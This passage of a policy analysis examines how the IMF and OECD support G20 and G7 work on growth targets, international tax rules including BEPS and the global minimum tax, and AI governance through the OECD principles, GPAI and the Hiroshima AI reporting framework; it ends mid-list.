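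The later figures somewhat overstate the members' progress, because they include new promises from the summits at Antalya in 2015 and Hangzhou in 2016. The increase from 0.8 to 1.2 percent also came mostly from infrastructure spending, and the structural reforms that the strategies were supposed to encourage contributed less. The most that members could still achieve by 2018 fell from about 1.5 percent in the 2016 estimate to 1.4 percent in the 2017 estimate, probably because late reforms had less time to work.

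Governments knew they were behind, as the IMF had told the G20 in 2016. In April 2017 the European Union's finance ministers conceded in a document for a G20 meeting that the members would probably miss the goal, according to *Europe admits G20 economies will miss extra growth target*, a Reuters report in The Daily Star. The ministers wanted to reflect on the reasons and the "appropriate communication".

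The G20 published its own final update in 2018, in the *Buenos Aires Action Plan*. The leaders reported that they had achieved "more than half" of the goal and blamed slow implementation for the shortfall. They also expected the reforms to add more than 2 percent to GDP in the longer term. That is possible, since regulatory changes can take many years to affect output, but the leaders did not set a new deadline to replace the original one.

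All these figures estimate what the reforms were worth, but actual output did much worse. Triggs (2015), in *G20 Leaders Falling US$4 Trillion Short Of Growth Target*, compared the goal with the IMF's forecasts at the time and found a $4 trillion shortfall. Because the goal was to add $2 trillion to the IMF's 2013 forecast, the G20 economy was heading for about $2 trillion less than that forecast. Shortly before Argentina's 2018 presidency, an article reposted by Giving Compass put GDP more than 3 percent below the 2013 forecast and over 5 percentage points short of the goal.

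According to the same article, the G20 had by then quietly stopped using the 2013 forecast and measured only the effect of its reforms. The article defended the change, with some reason, because a fall in commodity prices or a recession in Brazil has little to do with whether governments kept their promises. However, the effect of reforms can only be estimated with a model, so nobody could check the G20's success against published GDP figures.

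### Why good figures were not enough

The IMF and the OECD did the work the G20 asked for. They used the same method each year, told the members that they were falling behind and explained why, but the members still missed their growth target by a wide margin.

One reason is that the goal was collective. A government that delayed a difficult reform lost little, because no published figure showed its own share of the shortfall. Even when the IMF and the OECD reported that several large countries were behind the average, they did not name the countries. A finance minister could tell the public at home that other countries were to blame, and the public had no way to check.

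Domestic politics also mattered. Reforms that open a protected industry or loosen labour rules usually hurt a few people immediately and help many people later, and a growth estimate from the IMF and OECD does not change how those few people vote.

It is harder to know whether the process made any difference. The share of Brisbane commitments that were complete rose from 49 to 61 percent while the organizations were checking them, but governments might have carried out the same reforms without the G20. The Lowy Institute's *Why G20's growth pledges have foundered* noted that the IMF had mentioned the growth strategies in only one of the eight updates to its world forecasts published since February 2014. It suggested that the IMF either thought the reforms would have happened anyway or doubted that governments would carry them out. Filtering out old promises does not solve this problem, because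 a government could have introduced a new reform in 2014 for reasons unrelated to the G20.

Defenders of the process can reply that shared figures narrow disputes, even if they don't produce reforms. Some evidence for this comes from the 2011 review, where most of the IMF's directors said the Mutual Assessment Process had opened new channels to G20 policymakers and given the IMF's advice more influence. The directors were judging their own institution after less than two years, and many represented G20 governments, so their view is useful but not independent.

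The Brisbane figures provide better evidence. Governments often present an old promise as a new one, and the three organizations limited this by checking each year's list against the earlier ones. They found that only 56 percent of the key commitments from Antalya were new, compared with 63 percent from Hangzhou and 67 percent from Hamburg. Members also came to accept roughly the same account of their failure, whereas without an outside count each government could have given its own. The European ministers expected to miss the goal, and the G20's own "more than half" is close to the 57 to 60 percent that follows from the 2017 estimate.

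Even when countries agreed on the figures, they could disagree about who should change policy. The United States and Germany could accept the same estimates of the US deficit and the German surplus, yet each expect the other to act first.

### The missing invitations to Miami

The host's control over invitations, which the United States used to exclude South Africa, also covers the IMF and the World Bank. The heads of both have usually attended G20 summits as guests because of the posts they hold.

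In early December 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had not invited the heads of the IMF and the World Bank to the G20 summit in Miami. *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) describes the decision as part of the American effort to streamline the G20. Bloomberg had the story first, and The Straits Times carried its report as *US snubs IMF, World Bank chiefs from Trump’s G-20 leaders summit* (2026). Both agencies relied on unnamed sources, and the White House did not immediately comment. An IMF spokesperson confirmed that its managing director, Kristalina Georgieva, would not attend, while the World Bank said it had not yet received an invitation.

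Georgieva had attended every G20 leaders' summit since she took office in 2019, and the World Bank's president, Ajay Banga, had attended all three since 2023. Leaving them out does little to shorten the guest list, since Secretary of State Marco Rubio expected 34 countries, including 12 to 14 observers. Reuters reported that the two institutions' relations with the Trump administration had improved since its early criticism of their work on climate change and other subjects, so hostility does not fully explain their exclusion either.

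Britain has privately indicated that it plans to invite the heads of both institutions to its summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to Reuters. Debt and international finance are likely to be among Britain's priorities. If it does invite them, the two institutions will have lost their places for only one year, and the preferences of successive hosts will have decided both their exclusion and their return.

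The IMF's technical work for the G20 is separate from a seat at the summit. IMF staff deal mostly with finance ministries and central banks, and the OECD also takes part in the Framework Working Group, which it supports and where officials prepare the G20's discussions on growth. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported any end to this work, and the IMF said it remained closely engaged with the American authorities. Georgieva and Banga also attended G20 finance meetings in Bangkok in October, according to Fakti.bg's *US Did Not Invite IMF and World Bank Chiefs to G20* (2026). Cotidianul (2026) noted that the IMF's 2026 annual report still emphasized its economic advice to the G20.

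By missing the summit, Georgieva loses the chance to press her advice on heads of government who can overrule their finance ministers. The IMF also does its technical work for the G20 on request, so a host that wanted fewer reports could try to persuade the other members to ask for fewer. The IMF would still publish its own world forecasts and review its members' economies, because those duties come from its treaty. But it would lose the occasion when the largest economies submit their plans together and discuss how those plans fit together.

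### The growth targets on the six functions

The scores cover the work that the IMF and its partners did for the G20 on growth.

| Function | Score | Who did the work, and how well |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Strong | IMF, OECD and World Bank staff tracked promises from one summit to the next |
| Drafting | Mixed | IMF staff wrote the assessments, but deputies and ministers wrote the conclusions |
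| Logistics | Weak | The IMF collected the members' data, while each presidency ran the meetings |
| Analysis | Strong | The IMF and the OECD combined their models and their knowledge of each country |
| Monitoring | Mixed | The checks were regular and public, but published totals hid each country's share of the shortfall |
| Contact with outsiders | Weak | The IMF's 2009 plan drew in other international organizations but gave business and civil society no part |

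In 2009 the IMF tentatively estimated that the first year of this work would require fewer than ten additional full-time staff, because its economists already had forecasts and contacts for every G20 member. It expected to find them by moving existing staff and filling vacancies. The IMF bore the cost, although many of its member countries have no seat in the G20. In 2011 most of its directors thought the benefits to the whole membership justified the expense, though some wanted to keep monitoring it as it grew.

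## The OECD and international tax rules

Every G20 country belongs to the IMF, so membership was not an issue when the IMF analysed growth for the group. It was an issue for tax, because from 2009 the G20 gave most of its tax work to the OECD. Eight of the 19 countries then in the group (Argentina, Brazil, China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) did not belong to the OECD, which then wrote rules meant for well over a hundred countries. The OECD let non-members join the tax negotiations without joining the organization, and governments still disagree about whether that was enough.

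### Why the G20 chose the OECD

International tax rules go back to the League of Nations, which produced the first model tax treaties in 1928. In a tax treaty, two countries agree which of them may tax a given kind of income, so that a company does not pay twice on the same profit. The OECD later inherited this framework (Bajpai, 2026, *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained*). Its Model Tax Convention became the usual starting point for new treaties, and its guidelines on "transfer pricing" explain how a multinational should price sales between its subsidiaries. The OECD also had a permanent tax staff and a committee where senior officials from national tax administrations had worked together for decades.

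No other organization had all of this. The United Nations had its own model treaty but only a small staff and a part-time committee of experts. The IMF advised governments on their tax systems but did not write rules for them. The choice also suited the 11 G20 countries that belonged to the OECD, including the whole G7, because their officials already knew its committees and helped run them.

The OECD also needed its work for the G20. An OECD contributor to a journal of the Japan Economic Foundation worried about how the organization could stay relevant as economic power moved to emerging economies and the G20 became the main economic forum. Wouters and Van Kerckhoven (2011), in *The OECD and the G20*, argued that serving the G20 gave the OECD a renewed role in world economic governance. The work also brought the OECD closer to large countries outside its membership. In 2011 OECD ministers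 made partnership with Brazil, China, India, Indonesia and South Africa a priority, and the OECD drew officials from all five into its committees. The title of Rewizorski's *A partnership of convenience* describes the relationship well.

### The push against bank secrecy

A tax office cannot tax money in a foreign account if it doesn't know the account exists. Before 2009 several financial centres, including Switzerland and Luxembourg, rarely gave foreign tax offices the names of account holders. The OECD had a standard requiring countries to exchange such information on request, even where national law protected bank secrecy, but many financial centres had not put it into practice.

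The G20 leaders, meeting in London in April 2009, declared that "the era of banking secrecy is over" and threatened sanctions against countries that refused to cooperate. They had no list of such countries and no staff to draw one up. The OECD supplied a progress report that sorted financial centres into three groups: those that had substantially implemented the standard, those that had only promised to, and four that had made no promise (Costa Rica, Malaysia, the Philippines and Uruguay). All four committed to the standard within days.

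To reach the top category, a jurisdiction had to sign at least 12 agreements to exchange information. Agreements were easy to count, but a financial centre could sign them with partners whose residents kept little money there. The count also did not show whether the centre's banks would answer a request.

Governments therefore rebuilt an existing OECD body, the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, at a meeting in Mexico in September 2009. They opened it to financial centres and developing countries on equal terms with OECD members, gave it its own staff within the OECD and told it to review every member. Reviewers from other tax administrations check a country's laws first and then how it handles actual requests for information. The method resembles that of the Financial Action Task Force.

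The G20 later asked countries to share account information regularly, as well as on request. Under a standard the OECD published in 2014, banks report foreign residents' accounts to their national tax office, which sends the data each year to the countries where the account holders live. The first exchanges took place in 2017. The United States never adopted this standard and uses a separate system under its own law.

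The Global Forum now has more than 170 members. EY's *OECD releases 'Secretary-General Tax Report'* (2026) says that most of the jurisdictions reviewed are rated compliant or largely compliant for exchanging information on request. Seventy-six jurisdictions have committed to exchanging information on crypto-assets, beginning in 2027. The ratings measure cooperation between tax offices, not how much hidden money has been found. Owners can still move hidden money into assets the system covers poorly, such as real estate. South Africa's G20 presidency asked the OECD for a voluntary framework for exchanging property records, which the OECD delivered with its report to finance ministers in October 2025 (OECD, 2025).

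### How a company moves its profit

Hidden bank accounts are usually illegal, but multinational companies can often reduce their taxes legally by arranging for profit to appear in a country where they do little business. Tax officials call this base erosion and profit shifting, or BEPS. The "base" is the income a country can tax.

Suppose a large multinational sells its goods through a subsidiary in a country that taxes profits at 25 percent. This sales company earns €100 million and owes €25 million in tax. The group then transfers its trademark to a second subsidiary in a country with a tax rate of 5 percent. This brand company charges the sales company €80 million a year to use the trademark.

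The sales company can deduct this royalty as a cost, so its profit falls to €20 million and its tax to €5 million. The brand company pays €4 million in tax on the royalty. The group still sells the same goods to the same customers, but its total tax bill has dropped from €25 million to €9 million. The country where the customers live has lost €20 million in tax revenue.

Transfer pricing rules are supposed to prevent this. Under the "arm's length principle", the royalty must be what two unrelated companies would have agreed. But no unrelated company rents this trademark, so the tax office has no market price to compare the royalty with. The group's lawyers can defend a high figure, and the tax office may know very little about the foreign company that owns the trademark.

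### From the 2013 mandate to the 15 actions

Profit shifting became a political issue after the financial crisis, when governments were cutting spending and newspapers reported how little tax some well-known companies paid. The OECD published an action plan to address it in July 2013, and the G20 leaders endorsed the plan at St Petersburg that September. The eight G20 countries outside the OECD took part in the project on the same terms as OECD members.

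The OECD and its partners finished the work in two years. In October 2015 they published a package of 15 actions, which the G20 leaders endorsed at Antalya the following month. Some actions recommend changes to national law, such as limits on how much interest a company can deduct. Others revise the transfer pricing guidelines or provide a treaty through which countries can amend many of their existing tax treaties at once.

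Four of the 15 actions became minimum standards, which participating countries must apply and allow to be reviewed. Action 5 deals with special tax regimes that attract profit without real activity. Action 6 stops companies from claiming a tax treaty's benefits through a subsidiary that exists mainly for that purpose. Action 13 requires country-by-country reports, and Action 14 is meant to resolve disputes between tax authorities faster.

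The country-by-country report would help the tax office in the example. A multinational with annual revenue of at least €750 million must report its profit, tax and number of employees in each country where it operates, and tax authorities exchange the reports. The tax office could see that the brand company earns €80 million with, say, four employees. That would not prove the royalty is too high, but it would give the office a reason to examine it. Under the revised transfer pricing guidelines, the office can ask who really develops and manages the trademark. If those people work elsewhere, it has a case for moving some of the profit back to its own country.

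Countries have largely adopted the reporting standard. The OECD's *Country-by-Country Reporting* (2026) contains the ninth annual peer review, which covers 142 jurisdictions. The reviewers look at each country's laws, its exchange of reports and its protection of the confidential data in them. Individual companies' reports are not normally public, which campaigners regard as a serious gap.

### Letting non-members in

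The OECD and G20 countries had written the 2015 package, and low-tax countries outside both groups had no reason to apply it. If enough of them stayed out, companies could move their brand companies there.

In 2016 the OECD and the G20 created the Inclusive Framework on BEPS. Any interested country or territory could join if it committed to the four minimum standards, accepted peer review and paid an annual fee. Members could take part on an equal footing in reviewing one another and writing further rules. They did not have to join the OECD or accept its rules on other subjects.

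The Inclusive Framework had 147 members by January 2026. It works by consensus, a smaller steering group prepares decisions, and the OECD's staff serve as its secretariat. About 450 delegates representing 135 jurisdictions attended its plenary in Cape Town in April 2025, according to RegFollower, a tax regulation news site. Outside countries have gained more here than in the Financial Stability Board, where they have no seat in the Plenary.

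However, countries had equal footing only from the day they joined. The 2016 entrants could help decide how to review the four minimum standards and what to negotiate next, but they could not reopen the standards as a condition of joining. Refusing to join also carried risks. The European Union, for instance, can put a country that does not apply the BEPS standards on its blacklist of uncooperative tax jurisdictions.

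### The two pillars of 2021

The 2015 package did not settle how to tax companies that earn a great deal in a country without having an office or staff there. Several governments introduced their own taxes on digital services, which angered the United States, where most of the affected companies were based. The Inclusive Framework took up the dispute, and in October 2021 more than 135 members agreed to a deal in two parts, or "pillars".

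Pillar One would move taxing rights to the countries where customers live. It would apply to groups with revenue above €20 billion and a profit margin above 10 percent, and would reallocate a quarter of their profit above that margin. The OECD estimated that this would affect about $200 billion in profits and raise between $13 billion and $36 billion a year, according to International Tax Review's *Two-pillar solution will lead to more tax revenues, says OECD*. Large digital companies accounted for about half of those profits.

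In 2023, 138 members agreed on a statement covering the remaining parts of the deal, including a treaty to carry out Pillar One, according to Orbitax's *BEPS Inclusive Framework Members Agree on Package of Deliverables*. The home countries of most of the affected groups had to ratify the treaty, which in practice meant that the United States had to ratify it. The treaty has not taken effect.

Governments agreed on model rules for Pillar Two, the global minimum tax, and each wrote them into its own law, so they did not need a treaty. The rules cover groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million and are meant to make them pay at least 15 percent on their profits in every country where they operate. If a group's rate in one country is lower, it owes a "top-up tax" to make up the difference.

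In the example, the brand company pays 5 percent on €80 million. The top-up is another 10 percent, or €8 million:

| € million | No royalty | Royalty of 80 | Royalty and minimum tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit of the sales company | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Its tax at 25 percent | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Profit of the brand company | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Its tax at 5 percent | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Top-up tax | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| **Total tax** | **25** | **9** | **17** |

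The calculation leaves out the rules' exemption for a small part of the profit, which is based on a company's payroll and physical assets. A brand company with four employees would get little from this exemption, while a factory could get much more.

Three rules, applied in a fixed order, decide who collects the €8 million. Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side Safe Harbor Package* sets out the sequence:

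1. The brand company's country may collect it through a domestic top-up tax.
2. If that country doesn't, the country of the group's parent company collects it under the "income inclusion rule".
3. If neither does, other countries where the group operates can divide it among themselves under the "undertaxed profits rule".

The third rule gives countries a reason to apply the first two. If a low-tax country doesn't collect the top-up, another government will, so the company saves nothing and the low-tax country may as well take the revenue itself. The €8 million therefore usually goes to the low-tax country or the parent's country. The country where the customers live still receives €5 million instead of €25 million, and it benefits only if the company decides that profit shifting is no longer worthwhile. In the example, shifting still saves the company €8 million, half as much as before.

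### Who applies the minimum tax

By October 2025 more than 65 countries had begun to implement the deal, according to Finance News Network's *Global Tax Deal Revised with US Concerns Addressed*. They include most of the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia. Ireland and Singapore, which used low rates to attract foreign companies, now collect a domestic top-up tax. Among developing countries, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Malaysia, Mauritius, Nigeria, North Macedonia, South Africa, Thailand, Zimbabwe and Turkey had the tax in law by the end of 2025, according to *OECD’nin gözünden küresel asgari vergi* in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. China and India had not adopted it by then.

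Kenya and Nigeria both refused to endorse the 2021 deal but later adopted its top-up tax. Once other countries had adopted it, the two could either collect the tax on companies in their territory themselves or let foreign governments collect it. Their adoption shows that this incentive works, but it is weak evidence that they had come to think the deal fair.

The OECD published its first results on the tax in July 2026. It compared companies just above the €750 million threshold with companies just below it, and found that the tax had raised the tax rates of the companies it covered. It found no statistically significant fall in their investment or employment in the first year (OECD, 2026). The method is sensible because companies just above and just below the threshold are otherwise similar. But it provides less evidence about the largest multinationals, which are far above the threshold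 and have the most elaborate tax planning.

The tax raised an estimated €79 billion to €109 billion in 2024, or 2.4 to 3.4 percent of the world's corporate tax revenue, according to Euronext's *OECD says global minimum tax boosted revenue not job losses*. In early 2023 the OECD had forecast about $220 billion a year, roughly twice as much. Michel's *Global Minimum Tax Shortfall Undercuts OECD’s Own Selling Points* (2026) argues that the revenue is too modest to justify the tax's costs. Michel works at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally opposes higher taxes. The forecast assumed much wider adoption than the tax had in its first year, so part of the gap may close if more countries adopt it. However, the exemption that American companies received in 2026 will reduce revenue.

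### The American exemption

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump issued an order withdrawing the United States from the two-pillar project. His administration objected most strongly to the undertaxed profits rule, which it saw as foreign governments taxing American profits. If an American company paid less than 15 percent at home, perhaps because of tax credits for research, a country where it had a subsidiary could tax that subsidiary to make up the difference. The OECD saw this rule as what gave countries a reason to join.

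Congress then prepared to retaliate through Section 899 of a budget bill, which would have imposed extra American taxes on certain payments to people and companies from countries with "unfair foreign taxes", such as the undertaxed profits rule. In June 2025 the other G7 members agreed in principle to exempt American groups, and Congress dropped the section, according to Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax*.

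Many members of the Inclusive Framework feared that the concession would undermine the minimum tax and put other countries' companies at a disadvantage. After several months of negotiation, all 147 members accepted a "side-by-side" package on 5 January 2026. The package also simplified the rules for other companies, changed the treatment of tax incentives and kept domestic top-up taxes as the main protection for developing countries, according to the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package*.

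Any country can apply to benefit from the package if it meets certain conditions. Mondaq's *The New Pillar Two Framework* lists them. The country must have a corporate tax rate of at least 20 percent, a domestic minimum tax of at least 15 percent, no material risk that companies pay less than 15 percent on domestic profits, and a suitable tax on its companies' foreign profits. Only the United States had qualified when the package came out.

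If the group in the example has an American parent, then from 2026 only the brand company's country can collect the €8 million under the global rules, and only if it has a domestic top-up tax. The United States taxes some foreign profits under its own law, but that law largely pools profits from different countries, so a high tax rate in one can offset a low rate in another. A German or Japanese competitor with the same structure would still owe the top-up.

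Milin and Georges, in *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, call the new system flawed but better than abandoning the tax. *It's time to settle up*, an opinion article in IPS Journal, says the exemption leaves the reform "largely ineffective". The first view fits the rules better, because American companies still pay domestic top-up taxes wherever those exist. But low-tax countries adopted these taxes partly because another government would otherwise collect the money, and that is no longer true for American companies. The package provides for a review, probably by 2029, which should show whether any of these countries have repealed their taxes to attract American subsidiaries.

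How the governments reached the compromise also matters for the Inclusive Framework's claim to equality. The G7 governments settled the principle in June, under threat of American retaliation, and the other 140 members negotiated the details. Those members could have blocked the package, but they would have faced the same threat without the G7's support.

### When the G20 stopped asking

The United States took over the G20 presidency five weeks before the package came out. On 16 April 2026, finance ministers and central bank governors held their first meeting of the year in Washington. The OECD gave them its usual tax report, but EY noted that the American chair's statement did not mention international tax.

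The tax work continued anyway. In September the Inclusive Framework published new guidance and a method for reviewing national minimum tax laws, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance*. Until then, governments had only assessed their own laws. The Inclusive Framework has its own members and staff and no longer needs a new G20 request each year.

Other governments also asked the OECD for work. In a May communiqué, the G7's finance ministers said they expected a progress report on taxing the digital economy by the end of the year (Bloomberg Tax, *G7 Expects OECD Progress Report on Digital Tax Talks by Year-End*, 2026). In October the Inclusive Framework's members asked the OECD for a plan to continue the talks (Pinner, *Countries Want OECD Plan To Tax Digital Economy*, 2026). Pillar One was supposed to have solved this problem in 2021. The OECD's staff can keep a negotiation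 going through an unfriendly presidency, but they cannot conclude it unless the country with the most to lose agrees.

### The rival talks at the United Nations

African governments had meanwhile started a second process at the UN. In 2015 a panel led by former South African president Thabo Mbeki found that Africa was losing tens of billions of dollars a year to illicit financial flows. In 2022 Nigeria, on behalf of the 54 countries of the African Group, proposed a General Assembly resolution on "inclusive and effective" tax cooperation. The resolution led to negotiations on a treaty.

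A committee open to all UN members is drafting a framework convention and two protocols, one on taxing services sold across borders and one on tax disputes. According to *Global Tax Reform Talks At UN* (Shukla, 2026), the UN's Financing for Sustainable Development Office supports the committee. The committee first discussed drafts of all three texts in August 2026. Its sixth session opened in Nairobi on 30 November and was due to last until 10 December. Three more sessions are planned before the General Assembly receives the final texts in September 2027.

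Eight countries voted against the terms of reference: Australia, Canada, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Most European Union members abstained. The United States left the talks in February 2025 and has said it will oppose the outcome. One of its complaints is that the committee can decide by vote instead of by consensus.

Tax Justice Network's *UN tax convention* (2025), a page the campaign group updates during the sessions, describes the debates in Nairobi. Kenya presented an African proposal on dividing taxing rights fairly. Norway, France and Switzerland worried that the convention would duplicate existing systems for exchanging information, which the Global Forum oversees. Nigeria replied that some countries were still outside those systems and needed a legal instrument that included them. Sierra Leone complained that the draft article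 on taxing the very rich "ensures effective discussion about taxation".

The OECD's rules also shape the UN's rival texts. More than 100 civil society groups and trade unions objected that the two draft protocols relied heavily on transfer pricing and existing bilateral treaties, according to Eurodad's *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026). They want clauses that let a country join the protocols without committing to the present system. But thousands of treaties and national laws already use the OECD's concepts, so UN negotiators would find it difficult to start from scratch.

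### Did everyone get a say?

African governments and their supporters object mainly that most developing countries could join only in 2016, after the OECD and the G20 had chosen the problem in 2013 and the solutions in 2015. These countries then had to apply standards that others had written. The larger framework of the arm's length principle and the model treaty was even older.

Under the OECD's model treaty, only the country that receives a royalty may tax it. The UN's model also lets the country where the payment comes from tax it, at a rate the two governments negotiate. In the example, a 10 percent rate would give the sales company's country €8 million on the €80 million royalty, more than the €5 million it still collects on the company's profit. Poor countries usually pay far more in royalties than they receive, so the choice of model affects how much tax they collect.

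Lower-income countries also have more to lose in proportion to their budgets. The Tax Justice Network, which Bajpai quotes, estimates that they lose $47 billion in tax a year and that rich countries lose $433 billion. These losses equal 49 percent of public health budgets in lower-income countries and 9 percent in rich ones. The figures come from campaigners and include both corporate profit shifting and hidden private wealth, so they do not measure the cost of the OECD's rules alone.

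The OECD answers that the Inclusive Framework has 147 members, compared with its own 38, and that all 147 take part on an equal footing. It also says that developing countries receive practical help. According to Dünya, every developing country in the Inclusive Framework received an estimate of how the minimum tax would affect it, and 20 got direct advice on the tax and on reforming their tax incentives. The January 2026 package also kept developing countries' right to collect the top-up tax first.

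This is a good answer to the charge that the OECD shut poorer countries out after 2016, but it doesn't address the choices made earlier. An equal right to speak is also less useful to a delegation of two than to a ministry with a department for each subject. Consensus gives every member a veto in theory, but a small country that uses it alone takes a considerable risk. The American exemption has strengthened the critics' case, because the United States used threats to get a concession that most members could not have won by argument.

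The UN process has a better claim to have included everyone from the start, but the home countries of many of the largest multinationals may not join the resulting treaty. Tove Maria Ryding of Eurodad, a European network of campaign groups, has replied that American companies will still have to obey the laws of the countries where they do business (Eurodad's *Momentum builds in UN Tax Convention negotiations*). They will, but existing treaties often limit what those countries may tax. Some governments therefore support an obligation to renegotiate old treaties to fit the new convention (Pinner, *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations*, August 2026), though it would not bind countries that stay outside the convention.

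### The tax work on the six functions

| Function | Score | Who did the work, and how well |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Strong | OECD staff keep the records and wrote up ten years of BEPS work when South Africa's presidency asked for it |
| Drafting | Strong | The staff prepare the texts, and the Inclusive Framework's members negotiate and approve them |
| Logistics | Strong | The OECD runs a permanent calendar of meetings that does not depend on the G20 host |
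| Analysis | Strong | The OECD has its own economists and company data, though its revenue forecast was too high |
| Monitoring | Strong | Members review one another every year on the older standards; reviews of minimum tax laws are only beginning |
| Contact with outsiders | Mixed | Regular consultations, in which business has been better placed than campaigners |

The OECD scores higher here than the IMF did on growth, mainly because tax rules are easier to check. A reviewer can read a country's law and see whether it requires country-by-country reports.

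Companies have a recognized lobby, Business at OECD, which praised the Inclusive Framework in *G20 Inclusive Framework’s Global Minimum Tax Side-by-Side Package* for responding to its members' requests for simpler rules. Campaign groups can answer the same public consultations as companies, but many now put more of their effort into the UN talks, where they want the treaty to guarantee them a role in its members' future meetings.

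## The OECD and the G7's work on AI

On tax, the G20 leaders asked the OECD for new rules and endorsed the results, but on AI the OECD's members acted first, adopting a Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence in May 2019. The G20 leaders endorsed AI principles based on it the following month, according to the OECD. Governments have since brought much of their joint work on AI to the OECD's staff in Paris. In 2024 the G7 asked the OECD to find a way to monitor a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, and the OECD designed a questionnaire in which companies describe their own practices.

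### The principles of 2019

The Recommendation, which is not legally binding, sets out five principles for anyone who develops or operates AI. Systems should benefit people and the planet, respect human rights and fairness, be open enough for people to understand and challenge their results, and be secure and safe. Developers and operators should be accountable for how their systems work. The Recommendation also advises governments on subjects such as research funding and skills.

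Japan chaired the G20 in 2019 and had only a few months to find wording that both the United States and China would accept. The OECD's text gave Japan a finished draft. China, India and Russia, all outside the OECD, endorsed principles they had had no vote on. The general wording probably helped, because a government can support fairness and accountability without changing its laws.

The OECD also has permanent staff and committees to maintain its standards. OECD countries revised the principles in 2024 to take account of generative AI models such as ChatGPT, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues note in the Brookings Institution study *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (2026). Under the revised principles, people should be able to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. The OECD publishes an index of countries' progress in carrying out the Recommendation.

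### The Global Partnership on AI

France and Canada wanted a body that would study AI as well as agree on principles. In December 2018 they proposed an international panel of experts, modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The United States did not support the proposal at first, and the project became a looser Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which 14 countries and the European Union launched in June 2020.

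The founders kept the Global Partnership on AI separate from the OECD but placed its secretariat there. This allowed India and Singapore, which don't belong to the OECD, to be founding members. Experts from universities and companies could run their own projects, with support from research centres in Montreal and Paris, while governments continued to negotiate policy in the OECD's committees. The Financial Action Task Force has a similar arrangement with the OECD but, unlike the partnership, has rules to enforce.

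By July 2024 the partnership had 29 members, according to Business Standard. That month its ministers met in New Delhi and agreed to merge it with the OECD's AI work. The merged body kept the partnership's name and brought together 44 countries (OECD, 2024), which means the OECD's 38 members and six others. All take part as equals, and a new country can join only by consensus of the existing members. A ministerial council, a plenary and a steering group run the partnership, and the OECD's staff support all three, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*.

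The official accounts of the merger don't mention any earlier problems. The OECD said it would combine the two bodies' expertise and extend their reach. But Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported that the merger was partly meant to involve more developing countries, and took it as a sign of how hard it is to reach a global consensus on AI.

The membership figures support that reading. After four years the partnership had fewer members than the OECD, and about fifteen OECD countries had never joined. Two overlapping groups of governments were working on AI policy and relying on the same organization for staff. The merger dealt with the duplication but did less to widen membership. The partnership has 44 countries, not including China, while the OECD's tax framework has 147. New members must also commit to the OECD's Recommendation, much as countries that joined the tax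 talks in 2016 had to accept standards already written.

In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argue that the partnership left another gap, since no existing forum dealt specifically with the most capable AI systems. They argue that the AI summits succeeded partly by filling it.

### A code of conduct and a request to the OECD

Japan held the G7 presidency in 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. At their Hiroshima summit in May, the leaders started the Hiroshima AI Process, and in December their digital ministers adopted its main texts. These include guiding principles for everyone who develops or uses advanced AI and a code of conduct for the organizations that develop it. The code lists 11 actions, such as identifying and reducing risks, reporting publicly on what a system can do, and helping people recognize content made by AI.

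The code was voluntary, and governments had no way to tell who was following it. Italy took up this problem when it succeeded Japan. In the Trento Declaration of March 2024, G7 ministers committed to developing ways to monitor the code. Their working group then asked the OECD to identify suitable mechanisms, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

This task was like those the G20 gives the IMF, except that the OECD also had to win the cooperation of private companies such as Google and Microsoft, which it could not command.

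Seventeen organizations joined a task force to advise on the design of the reporting framework. In the summer of 2024 the OECD ran a pilot and collected comments from industry, academics and civil society. It opened the framework to companies on 7 February 2025, just before the AI summit in Paris. By then the G7 presidency had passed from Japan, which wrote the code, to Italy, which asked for the monitoring, and then to Canada, which held it when the first reports came in. The OECD's staff kept the project going through all three presidencies, which the G7's national teams would have found hard to do.

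### What the companies are asked

The original questionnaire had 39 questions in seven sections. The sections covered how an organization identifies risks, how it manages them and protects its systems, what it publishes about those systems, who is responsible inside the organization, how it marks AI-generated content, what safety research it pays for, and how its work benefits society. Companies answered in their own words, with no limit on length.

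The OECD published the first 19 reports in the spring of 2025, including those from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Six more organizations, including Amazon and the Indian company Infosys, had reported by the end of the year. *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*, in the trade publication Alliancy, called this a modest result for a project backed by the G7's governments.

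Bogen and colleagues studied 24 of the 25 reports. The submissions they list varied in length and coverage. Microsoft wrote 60 pages, Anthropic 10, and Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea 14. TELUS Digital, a Canadian company, submitted 43 pages but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI.

The reports also differed in what they covered. Thirteen described practices across the whole organization, ten also gave information on particular models, and one concentrated on specific models. Some organizations wrote as AI developers and others as AI users. A reader comparing two companies could easily find that they had answered different questions under the same heading.

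### The French revision and the second round

The OECD revised the questionnaire in 2026, after a pilot with organizations from seven countries, and launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May, the day before the G7's digital ministers met there. Model developers, companies that build applications and companies that only use AI now get questions suited to their role. Several questions combine tick boxes with space for an explanation, so readers can count how many organizations claim a practice. The new version also adds questions about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence.

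The OECD wanted to reach beyond large model developers and make reporting easier for small companies. At the launch, it named more than 50 organizations that had promised to report (OECD, 2026), many of them French. By the end of November, fewer than half had done so. Amazon and the French model developer Mistral AI were among those without a report in the new round.

The second round was still larger than the first. The OECD published 31 reports on 2 October and four more in November:

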